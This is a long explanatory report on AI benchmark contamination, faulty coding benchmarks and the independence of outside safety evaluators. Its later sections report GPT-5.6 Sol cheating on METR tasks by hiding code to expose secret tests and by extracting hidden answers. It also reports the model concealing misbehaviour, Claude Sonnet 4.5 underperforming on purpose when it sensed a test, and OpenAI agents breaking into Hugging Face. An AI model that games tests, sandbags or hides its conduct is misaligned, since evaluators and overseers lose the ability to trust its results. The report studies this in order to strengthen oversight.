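In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported evidence that Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, was optimised toward Terminal-Bench, which grades each task with hidden tests. Their technical report has not been peer reviewed. In 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 kept applying the original rule.

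Qin and colleagues repeated the study with Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the version used in the Intelligence Index. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for K3. When the researchers started each model's reasoning for it and asked it to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6 of 66.

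A language model decided what counted as a hidden rule, and some of these cases may be good guesses. In one example, Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach and listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Ranges for the four voices are standard in music textbooks, so the model could have produced similar ones without seeing the test. Another example is harder to explain as a guess. On a task about measuring radioactivity in food, the model considered a correction that it had a physical reason to make, then left it out because its instructions supposedly forbade it. The task contains no such instruction, and the model's answer was within the range the hidden test accepts.

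The clearest evidence comes from base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it several solved examples and then a new question. The model answers and, if nothing stops it, keeps writing more questions in the same format. Qin and colleagues let four base models do this on 20 benchmarks, then checked whether the extra questions came from the test set. They counted a match only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the reference answer, and they excluded everything in the model's input.

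After answering a HumanEval programming problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in the test set, in order and with their reference solutions. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from the original.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Tencent Hy3-preview-Base | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Base | Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) recited | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
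| OpenBookQA (school science) recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) recited | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) recited | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Average score on all 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with recited items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

Qin and colleagues rightly don't count the matches in the WinoGrande row as evidence of leakage. The benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that has just read one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. All four models match about 13% of the test set this way.

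The last row overstates the problem. Qin and colleagues give a model no credit for any question it can recite, even if it could have solved that question without memorising it. This lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, but a model this strong can surely solve more than one school arithmetic problem in six. Its true ability is somewhere between the two figures, and testing it on new questions like those in GSM1k would show where. ERNIE's fall from first to last in the adjusted ranking therefore shows how much of its lead we can't trust, but not that it is the weakest of the four.

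The table also does not show that Baidu added the tests on purpose. HumanEval has been public since 2021 and GSM8K is about as old, so copies of both are common on the web. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cites a 2024 analysis which estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million samples of benchmark material. But DeepSeek and Tencent presumably also trained on web text, and their models recite very little. ERNIE writes out the questions in test-set order, which suggests that whole test files were in its training data. Because four quite different benchmarks are affected, Baidu probably either filtered its data badly or included the files deliberately. Either way, its published scores on those benchmarks are unreliable.

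Most of this evidence concerns Chinese models because outsiders can examine them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release their latest base models, so outsiders can't run the same test on them. Epoch AI suggests that makers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. That may be right, but part of the apparent difference could arise because those models are easier to inspect.

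### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

A lab can inspect a benchmark closely because it has many models, many records of their attempts and money to pay engineers. OpenAI has inspected two widely cited programming benchmarks this way and stopped recommending both.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a report of a real bug and the code from before the fix. The model's fix has to pass hidden tests from the original repair. OpenAI made this version in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and remove the bad ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

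OpenAI then audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company reported that 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the description. The faults fell into three groups:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.
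- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One original repair fixed three faults, while the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where we would expect to find most of the faulty ones. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could legitimately pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. Faulty tests therefore explain some of the slowdown, and a score well above 84% would be suspicious.

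OpenAI first noticed contamination in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. It had probably read the software's release notes, which effectively contaminated the test. But the notes are public and useful to any programmer, so this is little evidence that OpenAI was training for the test.

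OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check for this, and people reviewed the strongest examples. All three models could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Given little more than a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change to a rule for valid usernames.

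All three labs' models had seen at least some of the benchmark. OpenAI also reported that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it. It published examples of recall, but not how many tasks each model remembered or how this affected its score. The contamination may well be accidental, since labs train on public code and the benchmark's code, bug reports and fixes are all public. It is therefore a poor guide to how much labs target the benchmark.

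*SWE-ABS* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that the same benchmark also accepted incorrect fixes. The researchers used language models to write stricter tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, designed to catch fixes that look plausible but are wrong. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submitted fixes. The top five agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Some of the new tests may be too strict, although the researchers included a step to prevent that. SWE-bench Verified thus seems to have failed some correct work and passed some incorrect work, and these errors don't necessarily cancel out for any given model.

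#### SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI had built it with longer, more realistic tasks, including 731 in the public set. OpenAI checked it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months that began before this recommendation. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which it described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and two groups reviewed them separately. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. That could be too low, because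 neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed.

These faults don't explain the rise in scores. The tasks were just as broken when the best model scored 23.3% as when it scored 80.3%, so the improvement must have come from something else, such as better models, better harnesses, contamination or answers that agents looked up. But the faults do affect what the top score means. The AI-assisted review found that 4.1% of the benchmark had tests that were too lax, while the other broken tasks, about 23%, generally make it harder for a good solution to pass. A model that failed all of that 23% could score at most about 77%. The best model scored higher, so it must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, as a good engineer might, or it may have known or found the original fix.

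OpenAI stood to benefit if this second audit discredited SWE-Bench Pro, because its best model that month, GPT-5.6 Sol, trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on it by about 15 points. The audit still probably explains why the Astra launch page in September omitted the benchmark.

But OpenAI also had reasons not to publish either audit. It had made SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-Bench Pro only months earlier, so publishing each one meant admitting a mistake. It also disclosed contamination in its own model. *SWE-ABS* provides outside evidence that SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests. An evaluator could best check the second audit by recalculating the ranking using only the sound tasks. If the gap between Fable 5 and Sol stayed about the same, the faulty tasks would explain little of OpenAI's deficit.

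### The same test under stricter conditions

Researchers can also keep the tasks the same and change what the model is allowed to do during the test. A programming agent usually works in a copy of a real project, with tools and sometimes an internet connection. It has to repair a fault that somebody fixed long ago, so it may be able to find the existing fix. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* and other sources show that models can satisfy some scoring systems without solving the task.

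Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that in tests by Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro under standard conditions and 73.0% under strict ones. For the strict conditions, Cursor blocked nearly all internet access and removed the project's history, which could include the later repair. News reports sometimes attribute the fall to the loss of internet access alone.

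An AI auditor read all 731 of Opus 4.8's standard attempts and judged that nearly two-thirds of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Those successes account for about 55 of the model's 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points under the strict conditions, when it couldn't look up the answer. If nothing else changed between the runs, the model solved about three-quarters of those tasks on its own under the strict conditions, so it had often looked up fixes it could have worked out.

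The distortion is still large enough to affect comparisons between models. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under strict conditions on the same benchmark. On a related test with several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points under standard conditions and about six under strict ones, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. GPT models generally lost less than Opus 4.8.

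Cursor sells Composer 2.5, which competes with the other models in the comparison, and it recommends private benchmarks such as its own. But Composer 2.5 did worst, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the study does not simply favour Cursor's product. Some of the losses may also come from blocking legitimate help, since programmers often look up documentation online. The size of the gap also depends on the wording of the prompt, as Jain found that agents tried to find the answer more often when told to keep working without stopping.

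Other tests also indicate that the problem is widespread. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a 21.48-point gap between the scores of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, under standard and stricter conditions. Poolside, a lab that makes programming models, wrote in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that models could exploit all four of the agent benchmarks it used, at least to some degree. Poolside fixed its copies of the tests and reported no significant exploitation by its own models afterwards.

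A model can find the answer during a test without having been trained toward that test. The lab may only have trained a resourceful agent that uses whatever is available. Training may still have taught the model to look up fixes, if doing so also worked in its training environments. Jain's results fit that explanation but don't test it.

#### The harness as a rival explanation

Even two honest measurements of the same model can differ by as much as the gaps above. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran several models on SWE-Bench Pro with the project history hidden and access to the main code-hosting site blocked. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares a plain harness, the same for every model, with OpenAI's Codex and with the scores that labs had reported:

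| Model | Reported by the lab | Plain harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | |

Nearly all of the 15-point gap between GPT-5.4 nano's reported and plain-harness scores disappears in Codex, the harness that OpenAI's customers use, so the gap is not good evidence that OpenAI inflated the result. For the full GPT-5.4, a gap of three points remains, about what chance can produce between two runs of 731 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better in CAIS's test than in Anthropic's own, which agrees with Jain's finding that this model gained almost nothing from open access.

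The harness may also explain part of the gaps in other studies that compare a lab's score with an outside evaluator's. It can't explain the MaxxBench drops or Cursor's results, because in those studies the same people ran both sides of the comparison.

### Sorting targeting from its rivals

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick remains the best-documented case of deliberate targeting, because Meta said it had tuned the Arena version for conversation. The experiment in which researchers trained a small model on Arena data shows that such targeting can work, but not how often labs do it. The studies of fixed benchmarks give larger numbers but less evidence about intent.

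| Design | Result | Is it evidence of deliberate targeting? | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited against uncited benchmarks (Ho and colleagues) | Models 0.12 units better on cited benchmarks; not statistically significant | Very little either way; the test could miss a gain of several months of progress | Chance; differences in subject and difficulty between the groups |
| Newly written twins of a public benchmark (2024) | Up to 16 points lower on the twin, among 20 models | Some, for the models with large gaps | Accidental contamination; imperfect matching |
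| Small changes to familiar tasks (MaxxBench, rerun by Qin and colleagues) | 13.3 and 15.8 points lower on 89 tasks | Some; training on similar tasks would produce this result | Accidental contamination; the changes made the tasks harder |
| Hidden grading rules in a model's reasoning (Qin and colleagues) | 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1 of 63 for Kimi K3 | Some; the model probably saw test material, but nobody knows how | Accidental contamination; good guesses; errors by the AI judge |
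| Base models that recite test questions (Qin and colleagues) | 6.7% to 96.3% of HumanEval | Some for ERNIE, little for DeepSeek and Tencent | Accidental contamination through copies on the web |
| Audit of SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | 59.4% of 138 often-failed tasks faulty; models from three labs recalled some tasks | Little | Faulty tests; accidental contamination from public code |
| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI) | About 30% of 731 tasks broken | None; the audit concerned the tasks | Faulty tests, which can't explain the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% |
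| Strict against standard conditions (Jain) | Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% | Little; training may have encouraged the habit | Agents looked up known fixes; the strict conditions also blocked legitimate help |

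## Safety testing that depends on the developer's permission

Labs want high scores on coding benchmarks, but on safety tests they want a finding that the risk is acceptable. Safety tests measure whether a model could do serious harm, for example by hacking into a company or helping someone build a biological weapon, and whether it breaks rules when it detects no monitoring. If a test finds a serious risk, the lab may have to add safeguards or postpone a release.

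Safety evaluators need access to a model, and they have fewer ways than ranking services to work without the lab's help. Artificial Analysis can usefully rank a model after launch, but a warning about danger is most useful before launch, when only the lab can supply the model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, and METR worked in partnership with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

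### Time, money and the right to publish

Labs largely decide how long a test lasts. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for GPT-6 Astra, got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

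A short safety test favours the lab because it gives the evaluator less time to find dangerous abilities. An evaluator can prove that a model has such an ability by getting the model to use it, but can only argue that the ability is missing after trying hard and failing. If a model has a dangerous ability and testers have a one-in-ten chance each day of finding the prompt that reveals it, they will find it about 34% of the time in four days and about 88% of the time in 20. On a coding benchmark, by contrast, a lab would want the evaluator to have enough time to get the best out of the model.

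METR takes no payment from labs. It says it is funded mainly by donations and can't accept them from employees of the leading AI companies. But, as NPR notes, it uses a significant amount of free computing on the labs' models, and it disclosed in a report that this and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also shares a research centre with some lab employees, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with lab staff. METR could lose its access to the labs' models, rather than a fee, which is what the agency fears losing in the economists' model of credit ratings.

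The British government funds UK AISI, which is itself one of METR's funders. UK AISI therefore has weaker financial ties to the labs, but it too needs their agreement to test models before release.

Evaluators also have to keep labs' secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. The strictest rules cover unreleased models, including what they can do, who made them and when METR is testing them. Only the researchers directly involved know these things, and they use a codename for the model. As a result, few of METR's own staff can check the work while it is going on.

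The lab may also have a say over what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had worked under the same condition on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. According to METR (2026), the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and the review didn't change the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

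ARC Prize's policy rules out edits at a sponsor's request, so on paper its puzzle scores were better protected from the lab than METR's safety report was. There is a reasonable explanation, since OpenAI shared sensitive information with METR that ARC Prize doesn't need. But a lab that shares more information with an evaluator can also claim a right to check more of the evaluator's report.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

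For its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR got remote access to the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning. It ran its usual test of software tasks and fitted a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

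The test went wrong because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR considers it cheating to exploit a bug in the test or use a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

An invented example shows why this matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 40%, so its time horizon is shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is longer. If the evaluator throws out the attempts with cheating, the model has solved four of six, or 67%, and the estimate rests on fewer results. METR's three figures for Sol follow the same order:

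| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust.

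The lowest figure probably understates Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. In Cursor's tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 often looked up fixes it could have worked out itself. The highest figure includes credit for work Sol didn't do, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons that long. Excluding the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks its prompts and task wording can influence how often models cheat, so the cheating rate doesn't depend only on Sol.

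A lab could quote any of these numbers accurately in a launch text. An advertisement for a coding agent would benefit most from 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. A lab trying to reassure regulators would do best to quote 11.3 hours, which is also the result of METR's standard method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes 11.3 hours as roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A lab could also leave out the numbers and quote METR's conclusion that Sol didn't reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, but readers would then not learn that the main measurement had failed.

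METR published all three figures on 26 June, 13 days before OpenAI made the model generally available, so readers can check any such quotation against them. But METR needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish the report.

METR based its conclusion about risk on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. From these it judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. Outsiders can check the trend, but METR depended on the company it was evaluating for the scores. Its judgement may well have been right, though it is less independent than a measurement of its own would have been.

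The uncertainty in METR's estimates has been growing. Its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was about five times the bottom. For Sol, the top was eight times the bottom by the standard method and nearly 900 times with the cheating left out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in a November 2026 METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

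METR also found Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI's own monitoring had caught it concealing misbehaviour, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. This inference is reasonable but limited, because catching some misbehaviour doesn't tell us how much went unnoticed, and a model that was better at hiding would leave fewer traces. METR similarly wrote that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection.

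A safety finding can therefore become a training target, as a benchmark score can. A lab that trains away the faults an evaluator reports may get a better model, or one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, has evidence that the second outcome is a danger. In 2025 it found that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes underperformed on purpose and often knew it was being tested. A paper it published in July 2026 reports that the reinforcement learning used for real products makes models more inclined to do whatever they think the grader rewards. In February 2026, according to its *Scheming research*, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator can always refuse, but the public then gets no finding.

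Apollo's findings on recent OpenAI models are comparisons. It found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baseline models, and had said much the same of GPT-5.5. This wording suits a lab that wants to release its next model, and it could let risk build up slowly. If five models in a row were each 20% riskier than the last, each might pass as not substantially worse, yet the fifth would be about two and a half times as risky as the model before the first. Apollo uses several baselines, including older models, which makes such a buildup less likely.

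### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Testing a finished model shortly before release misses problems that arose earlier in development. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on how a lab monitors and restricts its agents, which an evaluator can't see through a remote connection to a model.

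METR had already tried a deeper kind of assessment in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication and could remove their own non-public information. METR mentioned these redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions.

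Any of the four companies could also have withdrawn without the public knowing, up until it approved the use of its information. All four stayed, but a fifth could in principle have withdrawn unnoticed, much as LexisNexis kept its results out of Vals AI's report on legal software. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. This protects working relationships, but readers would need those comparisons to judge which lab is the most careless.

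In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development and committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, which also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR reported that neither Anthropic's nor Accenture's press release mentioned the potential conflict of interest.

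Within a week of the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter with minimum conditions for embedding, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks that:

- evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the lab, and accept no payment that depends on their findings
- labs host several evaluators with different expertise
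- labs allow evaluators to publish, after a time-limited review that can remove only sensitive information
- evaluators have protection from retaliation, including funding they can count on after an unflattering report
- evaluators get the same access as the lab's own highly privileged employees.

Accenture appears to fail the first condition. Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis and Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI both signed the letter in a personal capacity. Their companies sell services to AI developers, so the companies might not qualify as embedded evaluators under its terms. The condition would exclude much of the existing market, though that doesn't make it wrong.

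On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can choose its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will check whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it.

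The newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Allowing Apollo to report refusals is better than the pilot's rule on redactions, because readers will at least know that something is missing.

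Critics say this isn't the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees from raising concerns privately. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

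The four organisations also differ in how independent they are. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests some independence.

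*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Apollo plans two reports from its four-month project, which would be often enough. The project then ends, though OpenAI describes it as a first phase.

An evaluator may find a lab's records convincing, but the public can judge only what the evaluator is able to publish, a further difficulty summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR's report on Anthropic, released on 5 November, is the clearest example so far. METR interviewed Anthropic's researchers, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence in forming its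 conclusions, but also that "We redacted a lot" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

His second reason is serious because publishing a recipe for faster AI would add to the risk METR was measuring. But outsiders have to trust METR on some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, because those findings were among the cuts, according to a METR statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

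The report also shows that a lab will sometimes allow an alarming finding to become public. But it is a weak test of METR's freedom, because Amodei was already warning that AI was moving too fast and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A harder test would be a finding that a lab's safeguards had failed in a way its executives denied.

### Who chooses the auditor

Labs granted all this access voluntarily. In late September, NPR reported that no law required labs to accept outside evaluations or specified how extensive they should be. It said the EU's AI Act recommends them for large developers but does not require them.

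That same week, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord, also voluntary, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. So the first test of the accord at OpenAI involves auditors that OpenAI picked, on terms it negotiated with each of them. They may all be good choices, as Mowshowitz thinks, but a lab with worse intentions could also pick its own assessors and call them independent.

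Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates could change this. Fathom, a non-profit, has pushed for legislation to create "independent verification organizations" that would check AI companies' work.

A legal right to test would do more than a rule against labs paying their evaluators, or at least against tying payment to the result. A payment rule would do little for METR, which already takes no money from labs and still depends on them for access. A lab that falls out with its safety evaluator can stop giving it access. American public companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, which is a real conflict of interest, but the law requires them to have an audit, so if an auditor resigns, they have to find another.

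Very strict independence rules, such as a ban on all personal and professional ties, could also leave the work to people who don't understand the models. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, puts the whole field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Disclosure, which METR already practises, is a more realistic minimum, though it tells readers about a conflict without removing it.

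In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit is slow and comes after the harm, but a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, possibly including the Slack messages that OpenAI's assessors can't read.

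## What evaluators do to protect their scores

Evaluators decide which questions to ask, which account to ask them from and what to tell readers about their dealings with labs, though they can't order a lab to hand over its records. They can also use encryption to keep labs from reading their questions. In August 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test one of its models with questions that the company was not supposed to be able to read.

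### Private tests

The most common defence is a held-out test set. If the questions and answers are unpublished, a lab can't train on them by accident and can't easily do so on purpose. In June 2026, held-out tests had 20% of the weight in version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis raised their share to 40% in version 4.2, 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5. Three new tests account for 35 of the 40 percentage points added: AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode 2.0 and AutomationBench-AA, a collaboration with the software company Zapier that uses tasks Zapier doesn't publish.

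These tests vary in how private they are. Hill-Smith told Latent Space in January that his company had published only 10% of its Omniscience questions, because a model could easily memorise the facts. CritPt keeps only its solutions private, and an official server marks the answers. A lab could still raise its score by hiring physicists to solve the 70 problems and training on their work. The FrontierCode tasks come from real open-source projects, ITHome reported, so a model may have seen the surrounding code, and perhaps the original change, during training. Cognition, which makes FrontierCode, also trains coding models, so at least one model developer can see the tasks.

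When an evaluator tests a closed model, even secret questions reach the lab's servers in readable form. The lab doesn't get the answers, but an expert or a better model could often supply them. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that test questions could accidentally leak into later training data even when labs promise to keep no copy. Most documented contamination involves public benchmarks, so leaks through an evaluator's own testing are a plausible risk but not a known cause of inflated scores.

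Grading a private test can reveal more of it to AI labs than running it does. According to the prompt that Artificial Analysis publishes, a language model grading an AA-Briefcase submission receives the task instructions, one marking criterion and the submission. The three judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the same judge always marks a given criterion. Each of these labs therefore receives about a third of the marking scheme, unless Artificial Analysis reaches the judges through another company's cloud. Smaller labs receive none of it. Nothing suggests that the three labs have trained on this material, and their terms for business customers generally rule it out, but the test's privacy still depends on trusting the companies at the top of the ranking.

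Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Because OpenAI could read the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, it could estimate that about 30% of them were broken. Nobody outside Artificial Analysis and its partners can do the same for AA-Briefcase or the private AutomationBench tasks. Artificial Analysis publishes a small sample of AA-Briefcase, which is enough to judge the style of the tasks but not to estimate how many are faulty. It could let outsiders check its past work by publishing each private test after retiring it.

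ITHome thinks the move to private tests has removed inflated scores. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by three points on version 4.3 of the index and by 12 on version 5. ITHome attributed the wider gap to the loss of points that models had gained from public question banks.

The individual results only partly support that. The 12-point gap is between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI had not yet released. Kimi trailed Opus most on HLE-Diamond (37% to 68%) and Terminal-Bench-Science (34% to 59%). Both tests are public. They count for 10% and 15% of the overall score, so together they account for nearly seven of the 12 points. FrontierCode, the main new private test, accounts for about three.

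Kimi led every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test whose hidden grading rules it sometimes stated while working. We would expect this if Kimi's scores on familiar public tests were inflated. Its weak result on Terminal-Bench-Science, which is also public but was new to the index, suggests that a test's age may matter as much as its secrecy, though Kimi may just be weaker at science.

### Anonymous retesting

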